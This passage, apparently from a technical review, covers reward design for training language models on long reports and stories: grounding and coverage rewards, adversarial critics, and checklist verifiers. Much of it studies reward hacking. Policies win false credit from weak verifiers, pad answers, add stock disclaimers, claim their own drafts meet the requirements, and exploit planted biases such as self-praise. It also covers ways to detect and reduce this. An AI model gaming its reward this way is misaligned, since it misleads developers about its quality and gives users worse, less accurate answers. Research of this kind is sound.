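| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail made the answers more factual and more detailed but less useful. The precision reward didn't shorten them, probably in part because its formula divides the number of supported claims by the total plus one, so a single correct claim earns 0.5 and ten earn 0.91. The relevance reward helped, but it judges each answer as a whole and can't identify which fact is missing.

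### From Refuse to Richness

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces these general measures of detail with a checklist for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each list the information that a good answer should contain, using a reference document if there is one. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, merges the lists, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points. A point is required if either of the first two models marked it as required, and optional otherwise. Using two models to write the lists reduces omissions, but the merged list can include unnecessary requirements from both.

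Let $r_t$ and $o_t$ be the numbers of required and optional points, and $r_c$ and $o_c$ the numbers that the answer covers. The coverage score is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c < r_t \\[2ex] 0.8 & \text{if } r_c = r_t \text{ and } o_t = 0 \\[1ex] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c = r_t \text{ and } o_t > 0 \end{cases}$$

If a checklist has ten required points and five optional ones, an answer that covers nine required points and all the optional ones scores 0.72, while an answer that covers only the ten required points scores 0.80.

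In the same call, the judge labels every sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory, or not in need of a source. The grounding indicator *G* is 1 if no sentence is unsupported or contradictory, and 0 otherwise. When the question comes without a document, the judge relies on its own knowledge.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of them with source documents. They compared five rewards, where *F* is the number of supported sentences and *P* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model:

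| Name | Reward |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | $G$ |
| Grounding with general measures | $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1P$ |
| Grounding and coverage | $0.5G + 0.5C$ |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P$ |
| Coverage only | $C$ |

The first three result columns below are averages over four tests of factual writing. CL-bench scores answers with task-specific checklists, and the creative-writing column shows the win rate against a fixed baseline. Each cell lists the Qwen result, then the DeepSeek result.

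| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.214 / 0.206 | 0.459 / 0.364 | 16.0 / 19.4 | 0.126 / 0.064 | 0.208 / 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 / 0.512 | 0.334 / 0.163 | 11.7 / 8.6 | 0.090 / 0.017 | 0.108 / 0.016 |
| Grounding with general measures | 0.308 / 0.496 | 0.418 / 0.223 | 19.9 / 8.9 | 0.131 / 0.025 | 0.206 / 0.024 |
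| Grounding and coverage | 0.258 / 0.499 | 0.480 / 0.457 | 23.0 / 17.3 | 0.135 / 0.075 | 0.180 / 0.028 |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | 0.273 / 0.382 | 0.499 / 0.461 | 24.9 / 17.8 | 0.136 / 0.095 | 0.292 / 0.058 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 / 0.149 | 0.546 / 0.528 | 36.0 / 34.5 | 0.159 / 0.092 | 0.376 / 0.056 |

Wang and colleagues don't measure how often the models refuse, despite their paper's title. The nearest evidence is that the DeepSeek model made less than half as many claims when it was trained on grounding alone. In early runs, its answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a fixed penalty for very short ones.

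The Qwen averages overstate the loss of coverage. About 70% of the drop under the grounding-only reward comes from a single test, in which the model writes biographies from memory. Coverage collapsed on that test under every reward, even the one for coverage alone. FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document, shows the effect more clearly. Training on grounding alone raised the share of fully grounded answers from 44% to 81%, cut coverage from 0.60 to 0.43, and halved the number of claims.

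Grounding training also hurt creative writing, unsurprisingly, since a story has to contain things that no source supports. Rewarding coverage alone gave Qwen its best creative writing result. The DeepSeek model won so rarely under any reward that the differences between its win rates mean little.

### Adding the two signals or multiplying them

The sum of grounding, coverage and preference was the only reward that improved both models on grounding, CL-bench and creative writing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to adding the signals. Under their formula, a draft with one unsupported sentence can still earn up to 0.5, so covering more points still raises the reward. Multiplying coverage by the grounding score, *G*, would give that draft nothing. The researchers say that multiplied rewards had the same weaknesses as grounding alone, but they report no scores for them. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026),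 a method for training research agents, also adds its signals, with half the weight on the checklist and a fifth on citation quality.

The preference term is less clearly useful for reports. The DeepSeek model wrote fully grounded answers 50% of the time without the term and 38% of the time with it, and coverage was almost the same. The term mainly helped with creative writing, and its judge was instructed not to focus on factual accuracy.

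A more serious problem for long reports is that *G* is all-or-nothing. If a report has 200 factual sentences and each has an independent 98% chance of being supported, fewer than 2% of drafts pass. Most groups then contain no passing draft, as with a long all-or-nothing checklist. In those groups, a policy trained on the sum can again earn more reward by inventing a cost.

Rewarding the share of supported claims would preserve some signal, but it can make the model's responses worse. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared such a reward with an all-or-nothing one on Qwen3-8B. The share-based reward lowered the model's AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2, partly because the model learned to write safe generalities, while the all-or-nothing reward left the score at 53.9. In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0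 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

A difference in rewards may explain why this result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that strict grounding makes answers thinner. Chen, Asai and colleagues' verifier failed a response only if a retrieved page contradicted it, so responses were not penalised for lacking evidence. They also penalised drift from the original model and stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. When the drift penalty was too weak, the policy again wrote short, uninformative answers. Their method can preserve the coverage a model already has, but it does not reward the policy for adding what is missing.

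### RLAC: checking only the most doubtful claim

Wu, Zhang and colleagues avoid checking every claim. A document is entirely correct only if its weakest claim is correct, so a perfect critic could point to that claim and leave the rest alone. RLAC trains such a critic alongside the policy:

1. The policy writes several drafts for an instruction.
2. The critic reads each draft and names a sentence and a short claim in it that is probably false.
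3. A program confirms that the claim really is in that sentence, so the critic can't earn a reward by inventing an error.
4. An external check compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise the policy earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. Both models train on the results with DPO.

In mathematical terms, the policy π maximises the probability of passing while the critic κ minimises it:

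$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)]$$

*s* is the instruction, *a* is the draft, *c* is the claim the critic chooses, and *R* is the result of the check. The critic can propose a requirement instead of a claim. In the paper's coding experiments, the critic writes a test that the program is likely to fail.

The factual experiment used 120 people from Wikipedia for training and 50 for testing. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B. FactTune-FS is an earlier method that checks every claim, and ArmoRM is the reward model from the RLCF comparison.

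| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | External checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 | – |
| ArmoRM | 21.02 | 10.02 | 0.677 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 20.65 | 5.99 | 0.775 | 341,657 |
| RLAC, fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 | – |
| RLAC, trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 | 48,000 |

RLAC was more accurate than FactTune-FS and used fewer checks. With Qwen3-8B, RLAC scored 0.889 using 76,800 checks, while FactTune-FS scored 0.867 using 438,949. Over three runs with the smaller model, RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, so the advantage seems unlikely to be luck. The gap was only one percentage point on medical topics, where the untrained model already scored 0.909. The check counts also exclude the computation needed to train and run the critic, so the total saving in computation is smaller than they suggest.

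Training with the fixed critic produced the highest share of correct facts, but the resulting policy stated fewer correct facts in total than the untrained model. The policy had learned to avoid the few kinds of error that this critic checked for, partly by making fewer claims. A trained critic keeps changing what it checks for. For example, the critic at first flagged the claim that Amina Wadud is a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it flagged a claim that Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a mosque, when the prayer took place in a church hall.

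RLAC has no separate reward for coverage. The instruction fixed the number of sentences, which limited how much the policy could shorten its answers. A long report would need a checklist to keep the policy from leaving content out. The critic would probably also need to propose several possible errors per draft, since finding one false figure in a 200-sentence report doesn't show whether the other 199 sentences are true.

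### Sources that disagree and claims that no source settles

Biographies are easy to check because most of the facts are on Wikipedia. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied research reports, which can contain hundreds of claims that each take hours to verify. They planted claims with known answers among the sentences that specialists checked in their own fields. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the planted claims correctly. Four in five of these claims were false, so the specialists must have missed at least about a quarter of the errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed evidence from AI agents that disagreed with the existing labels. People seem better at settling a specific dispute than at finding errors unaided, which is also a reason to use a critic like RLAC's.

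Checking citations takes less work, but a true claim can have a bad citation. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that citations did not verify 10% to 20% of the claims in financial reports by AI agents. One report gave the right price for Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys but cited a page that had never existed. Another said the UK competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the cited page gave the date as 3 November. A reward that treats these errors alike could teach the policy to delete a true price instead of finding a real source. *CompareDR* (2026) therefore has its verifier judge separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. If the verifier can't obtain the source, it doesn't count the claim as contradicted.

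Neither judgement resolves a conflict between sources. If one study finds that traders' takings fell after a street closed and another finds that they rose, the verdict on "takings fell" depends on which study the verifier retrieves. The report should describe both. *ConflictScore* (2026) tests a prompt that tells the model to attribute claims, acknowledge conflicting views and hedge when evidence varies. A training reward based on these instructions would need to limit hedging, because "some sources suggest" is easier to support than a plain statement and a policy could add it to every claim.

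Other claims cannot be verified yet, such as a forecast that the closure will revive the town centre within ten years. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) labels these "Unknown" instead of "Wrong", but a training reward still has to give that label a value. The policy learns to omit reasonable forecasts if the label counts as an error, but without a penalty it can fill a report with claims that nobody can check. A sensible compromise might be to accept uncertain claims only when the report presents them as uncertain and explains its reasoning.

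### One reward for thousands of words

When a program combines its verdicts on every claim into one reward, GRPO applies the same advantage to the whole draft, so most of the detail in the verdicts is lost even if they are all correct. Research agents have the same problem before they start writing, because the quality of a report doesn't show which searches were useful. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each research step its own credit for finding new evidence that supports a checklist item, though all the words of the final report still share one advantage. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 under ordinary GRPO. On the benchmark that scores facts and reasoning separately, the factual score rose by only 1.5 points, while the logical score rose by 6.

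Finer-grained rewards for the text itself date back at least to *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), which used separate reward models for parts of sentences, whole sentences and the complete response. *BALTO* (2026) penalises only the wrong words. If a report says that revenue declined by 11.4% and the figure is wrong, *BALTO* penalises only "11.4%". *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) does something similar for checklists by training a model to estimate which words are relevant to each item.

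These methods suit grounding better than coverage. They can penalise the words that state a false figure, but a cost left out of the report has no words to penalise, and the omission may result from a plan the policy made thousands of words earlier.

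## How training can raise the checklist score without improving the writing

The checklist score can rise without the policy's drafts getting better. The verifier may give false credit, for example by accepting "the scheme has cost implications" as a statement of what closing the street would cost. A better verifier would reduce false credit, but it can't make up for a checklist that omits something important. If no item penalizes padding, the council could receive a report that makes all five required points but buries them in twenty pages of filler.

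Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026).

### Measuring false credit

The experiment used GRPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two on 12,519 medical questions and two on 19,806 science questions. The weighted checklists came from RubricHub, a large model-written collection. In each field, one copy trained with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged the responses as a panel against the same checklists. None of the three had been used in the training.

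To choose the verifiers, the researchers compared several models' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on responses from the untrained policy. In this table, false credit is the share of all verdicts in which a model accepted an item that the panel rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: false credit | Science: agreement | Science: false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
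| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-4o-mini errs mostly by accepting items it should reject. In science, it wrongly accepted an item in 19.8% of verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 4.4%. The Qwen model did much worse, which is a concern for ACE-RL because its verifier was a smaller model from the same series.

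These figures describe responses from a policy that hasn't yet adapted to the verifier. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues calculate an exploitation rate every 25 steps. They find the items that the training verifier credits now but didn't credit at the previous check. The rate is the share of these items, by weight, that all three panel judges reject.

Suppose the verifier newly credits the council's report for including a reasoned recommendation (30 points), traders' objections (15) and the cost (10). An item counts as false credit only if all three judges reject it. If they all reject only the cost, the false-credit rate is 10/55, or 18%. If they all reject only the recommendation, it is 30/55, or 55%.

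With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, most of the policy's apparent new gains were false credit. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

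The rewards show that the rate rose not only because the policy had little left to learn, which would make errors a larger share of its few new passes. In medicine, the weak verifier's scores kept rising while the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Dash and colleagues had found that a policy can learn well from an error-prone verifier, but that depends on the errors being hard to exploit, and these weren't.

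The strong verifier's figures need more caution, because some of its apparent false credit may be the panel's mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts, using a score that gives passes and failures equal weight. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1 in the two fields, about the same as the panel's members, which scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The contrast between the two verifiers is more reliable than either rate alone.

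HealthBench provides an outside check because physicians wrote its criteria and a different model, GPT-4.1, applied them. The score of the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The drop is about a fifth of the earlier gain by these figures, although the paper reports a quarter. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. Each result comes from one training run.

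### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the verifier went wrong in each of 53,447 cases and then sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples here apply these types to the council's report.

| Type | Share | Item | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an item accepted as the whole | 36.0% | States the cost and who would pay it | The cost, but nobody to pay it |
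| Missing content treated as present | 34.6% | Explains why a trial should last six months | A six-month trial, with no reason for the length |
| Loose match | 29.4% | Compares traders' takings before and after closures elsewhere | General remarks on how closures affect trade |

The most common mistake, at 32.9% of cases, was to pass an item that joins two requirements with "and" when only one was met. This is a practical reason to use atomic items, which each contain one requirement. Writing a prerequisite into an item carries the same risk, because the verifier may check only half of the item.

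The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Clearer checklist items should therefore help with either verifier. Loose matches may be more of a problem in long reports, since a 5,000-word report usually contains a passage on roughly the right subject.

A draft can also earn credit by stating that it meets the requirements, as ACE-RL's trained models did when they ended a story plan by declaring it logically consistent. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports the same behavior in models trained on RubricHub. To measure its effect, the researchers search for drafts that contain such claims and have Qwen3-32B grade them again. The new prompt forbids credit for the claim alone and requires a quotation for every content item that the judge marks as met. The ban is needed alongside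 the quotation rule because the judge could otherwise quote a declaration of consistency as evidence.

### When the verifier is right and the response is worse

In their second experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare responses from the original medical policy and the one trained with the strong verifier. The models judged responses to 500 questions, first with the checklist and then without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions with the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. Since the same models judged the same responses both times, the verifier's mistakes can't be the main reason the checklist score rose without the writing improving.

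When the judges had no checklist, they also scored five qualities and the response as a whole from 1 to 7:

| | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The checklists put most of their weight on things a response should contain, and training raised the share of that weight that responses earned from 27.6% to 42.5%. For things to avoid, the share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a model can satisfy with a stock sentence.

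Responses nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the same questions were followed through training, responses that met more of the content items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect didn't rise (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, which is a risk of rewarding coverage without grounding.

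It is less certain how much worse the trained responses were, because the judges' instructions may have widened the gap. Even without a checklist, the instructions listed conciseness as one of five qualities and told the judges to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Trained responses often look like that long list. On HealthBench's questions, where responses grew only 1.7 times longer, the same kind of comparison was much closer. The original won about 57% of the pairs that had a clear majority verdict, and the overall score fell by only 0.24. No people compared the responses in either test.

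### Does this happen in longer writing?

Mahmoud and colleagues capped responses at 2,000 tokens, and responses after training averaged 5,778 characters, or only about 900 words. Their questions also had largely factual answers. Extending their findings to reports or stories would require separate evidence.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* covers writing, medicine, science and general dialogue, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. It trained Qwen3-4B three times in each field, using an ordinary weighted sum of the checklist scores as the reward. Two judges compared responses from the trained and untrained models without seeing a checklist. They judged each pair in both orders, and the table leaves out ties and pairs where the order changed the verdict.

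| Field | Untrained preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The medical result replicates Mahmoud and colleagues' finding with a different policy and different judges. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the response should not bury its referral to a doctor.

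In writing, however, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, and its WritingBench score rose from 49.2 to 64.6. This is the most relevant result for stories and other long prose. It suggests that a checklist doesn't have to make writing worse, and it fits ACE-RL's win rates on Arena-Write.

The difference between fields may depend on how easily a policy can satisfy the items. Before training, the researchers edited the model's responses and measured how the reward changed. In medicine, naming something on the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. In writing, naming an item raised the reward by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. A developer can run this test on any checklist with a few hundred extra verdicts. The researchers do not settle why writing improved, though they suggest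 that writing policies may work extra material into the text instead of tacking it on.

When two models judged the same science responses without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained model's and GPT-5.6-luna almost always preferred the untrained model's. A holistic judgement by one model is therefore not a neutral standard for deciding whether a checklist has gone wrong.

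Research reports probably fall between medical answers and creative writing, because they need both facts and a readable whole. The best evidence on them comes from Shao and colleagues, who found that training with evolving checklists improved DR Tulu on all four research benchmarks. However, a model that started reinforcement learning without first imitating sample reports earned a higher training reward than one that had imitated them, yet did much worse on the benchmarks. The researchers suggest that when every draft is poor, the verifier may favor some over others because of superficial features. Between checkpoints from the same starting model, the reward and the benchmark scores usually rose together. But all four benchmarks score reports against criteria, so they could miss the same flaws as the training checklists.

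### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, it is hard to know which of a verifier's preferences the policy is exploiting, or when it began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known preference to the reward. In its system, CHERRL, one judge scores the draft against its checklist as usual. A second judge checks only for a feature the researchers chose, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the reward if the draft has it. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

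They tried four features with Qwen3-4B on two data sets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations. The policy exploited the planted feature in six of the eight runs. In the other two, it never adopted blessing phrases in responses to general instructions or a special format in medical answers, perhaps because it rarely produced them by chance.

| Instructions | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
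|---|---|---|---|
| General | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| General | A special format | 0.86 | 301 |
| General | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature was associated with good drafts in the first 60 steps. If 20% of good drafts and 10% of poor ones contain a feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. Within each data set, the policy found features with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training, which makes a feature more common if good drafts tend to have it and so gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. If this holds for reports, the preferences to worry about first are those for headings, summaries and other things that good reports tend to have. The pattern comes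 from only six runs, but it also held in further tests with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

Once a policy finds a feature, it seems to exploit it faster if the feature is easier to write. Qwen3-4B could produce the planted words, blessing phrases or self-praise on request at least 95% of the time, but the special format only 66% of the time. The format was also the only feature that didn't spread rapidly once exploitation began.

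The damage extended beyond the training task. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after medical training with no planted bias, and 36.1 after medical training with a bonus for self-praise. On WritingBench, which is scored out of 10, the corresponding scores were 4.5, 4.1 and 3.3. Arena-Hard scores did not always show the damage. After training on general instructions, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, while the one trained with no planted bias scored 8.5. However, the planted bias was large and simple, and a real verifier probably has many small biases at once.

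Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs without being told which bias they planted. It compares early and late drafts, proposes what has changed, and searches for the step where the change began. The best version found the bias in all six cases, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined the steps separately, each missed three cases. A developer who reads samples from only one checkpoint may miss the same kind of drift, because a little self-praise in a single draft doesn't look suspicious.

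### Better verifiers and earlier stopping

Replacing the weak verifier with the strong one was the most effective remedy for false credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. It raised the final HealthBench score from 0.277 to 0.316, a larger gain than stopping the weak-verifier run at its peak would have given. It also reduced the loss in overall quality, judged without a checklist, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the strong verifier costs much more to run, and even the best of the four policies won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it was trained from.

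Stopping training early takes fewer resources if the developer can tell when to stop. The training reward doesn't show this, because with a weak verifier it keeps rising even when the writing isn't improving. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure called the self-internalization gap, which is how far the policy's normal writing is from what it would write if given the checklist. Measuring it requires no outside judge.

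For each of 300 test questions, the policy reads the checklist and writes ten responses. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with the checklist in its prompt and without it. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the gap is the average over all responses of

$$\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

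Suppose the two averages are −1.2 without the checklist and −0.9 with it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the checklist. As the gap approaches zero, the policy becomes about as likely to write the same text without the checklist as with it.

Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of when those scores did. With the weak verifier and policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. The gap is therefore an accurate signal, but by this measure, using it to decide when to stop improved the writing only slightly.

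The gap measures the difference between the policy and a version of itself that follows the checklist, so it can't detect a fault in the checklist. With the strong verifier, the gap kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without the checklist preferred the original policy.

In the same experiment, the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the checklist. No checkpoint from training with the weak verifier scored above 0.38 without the checklist in its prompt. When a developer can generate a checklist for each new request, as Writer-R1 does, showing it to the policy may help more than training on it.

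### Hiding some of the items

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make the checklist harder to exploit by changing which items count. At each training step, a program leaves out a random share of the items on each list and calculates the reward from the rest, using the same items for every draft in a group. A stock opening that satisfies "well organised" then earns credit only on the steps when that item counts. The verifier still judges the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra verdicts.

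They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model being trained on HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA, using those tests' own criteria. The table gives the 8B model's best score in 600 steps and its average over the last 200 steps.

| Items hidden | Medicine: best | Medicine: late average | Science: best | Science: late average |
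|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, when no checklist items were hidden, the model trained on science fell more than 21 points from its peak, and late in training all its responses reached the length limit. Hiding half the items reduced the drop to about 16 points. It also lowered the share of items that the training verifier accepted but Claude rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5%. In medicine, hiding 60% of the items was slightly worse than hiding none.

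Dropout slows the decline more than it raises the peak, so it does not replace early stopping. The science policy trained without dropout scored 67.5 at its best checkpoint, ten points above the late average of the one trained with half the checklist items hidden. Choosing the best of about 30 checkpoints inflates that score somewhat, but by less than ten points.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these settings, the 4B medical policy with half the items hidden. The first run averaged 26.2 late in training, three points above the run without dropout, but the second averaged 23.1, which is no improvement. Results also varied between runs for Block Dropout, a version that hides similarly worded items together so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same shortcut. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six published comparisons,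 but the largest lead comes from the second pair of 4B medical runs. In the first pair, Block Dropout was 1.1 points behind.

Dropout may work better on RubricHub's lists, which average nearly 30 items, than on short ones. The program always keeps at least three items, so it could hide at most two from a five-item list like the council's, and those two might cover the whole case for the recommendation.

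Yang and colleagues also tested a version of POW3R, which gives more weight to checklist items on which the current drafts differ. It finished at 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 for ordinary training. Those items may be the ones the policy is just learning to exploit, in which case the extra weight would speed up the exploitation. The version tested left out POW3R's smoothing of the weights over time, so this isn't a full test of the published method.

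### Changing what the reward pays for

Unlike hiding items or stopping early, RubricArmor and RLCF change the checklist itself. RubricArmor repairs it before training by looking for bad answers that pass it, and RLCF adds its universal item against padding and indirect answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares several changes to the reward itself on the 4B medical policy. It measures coverage, which is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, and appropriateness, which is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria about whether the response suits the user.

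| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, extra item on directness and fit | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Grouped items | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Grouped items, extra item on directness and fit | 35.3 | 43.1 |

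Limiting length barely helped, so long responses weren't the only problem. Adding one item on directness, scope and fit to the user recovered about eight points without reducing coverage, which supports the idea behind RLCF's universal item. Grouping the items recovered about eleven points, as did asking for a single score. The strong penalty for drifting from the original model kept appropriateness high mainly by preventing the policy from learning much.

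None of these policies scored as high on appropriateness as the untrained model, but the size of the loss depends on the judge. Training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge used for these scores, and by 8 points when scored by a judge from the same family as the training verifier.

Training the model to imitate sample responses from RubricHub, each of which had the highest checklist score of six attempts, did better than all of them. In a separate comparison, the model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria was slightly above that of the grouped method. However, it lost five to six points on two multiple-choice exams, one in medicine and one in science. A checklist can evidently be used to pick good responses from a few candidates without causing the collapse that follows hundreds of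 steps of optimising a policy against it.

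## What a checklist leaves out of a judgement of the whole

Even if every item belongs on the checklist and the verifier answers each one correctly, the score can differ from a careful reader's opinion of the document. The verifier may give the same answers for drafts that a reader would rank far apart. Adding up separate scores doesn't account for how one part of a document changes the value of another, and a list fixed in advance can't reward a merit its author didn't foresee. Judges who read the whole document avoid some of these problems, but they have their own biases.

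### Different drafts with the same score

A five-item checklist like ACE-RL's, with equally weighted items that a draft can meet fully, partly or not at all, has 243 possible sets of answers but only 11 possible scores. Of those sets, 51 give the middle score of 0.5, so a draft that partly meets every item gets the same score as one that fully meets two, partly meets one and fails two. When ACE-RL compares 32 drafts on a five-item list, at least three must have the same checklist score.

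Unequal weights can separate two drafts only if their checklist answers differ. Suppose two reports on closing the street meet all five of the council's items. Both score 1, even if one takes the councillors through the decision step by step and the other presents the same material as forty disconnected paragraphs.

In an experiment at Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026, *Aligning Autoresearch*) trained a model to continue published stories, once with a checklist reward alone and once with that reward multiplied by a second, which a program calculated from how closely the draft matched the author's sentence lengths, paragraphing, punctuation and similar features. Both trained models scored 8.2 on the checklist. But the first model's sentences averaged 27.1 words and the second's 19.7, compared with 17.1 for the authors' own. The untrained model's sentences averaged 13.4 words, so training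 on the checklist alone took them from too short to too long.

ACE-RL's gains suggest that a policy can still learn a good deal from a coarse score. Comparing two whole drafts also gives a coarse result, since it can only be a win, a loss or a tie. Whether the comparison is more useful than the score depends on how often it picks the better draft.

### Thirty legal tasks judged in two ways

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* on legal work such as summarising a credit agreement or outlining a reply brief. They took 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey's private collection, along with checklists that legal experts had written and other experts had reviewed. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote responses at three levels of quality. For each task, the prompts differed only in whether they set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, to "excellent",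 "good" or "intermediate". The intended ranking therefore came from the prompts, not from opinions of the responses, though a lawyer with over 30 years of experience considered the differences realistic.

The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored one response from each level against the checklist or compared the three responses in pairs. This produced 1,539 checklist scores and 1,530 comparisons.

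| | Checklist | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended ranking, after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |
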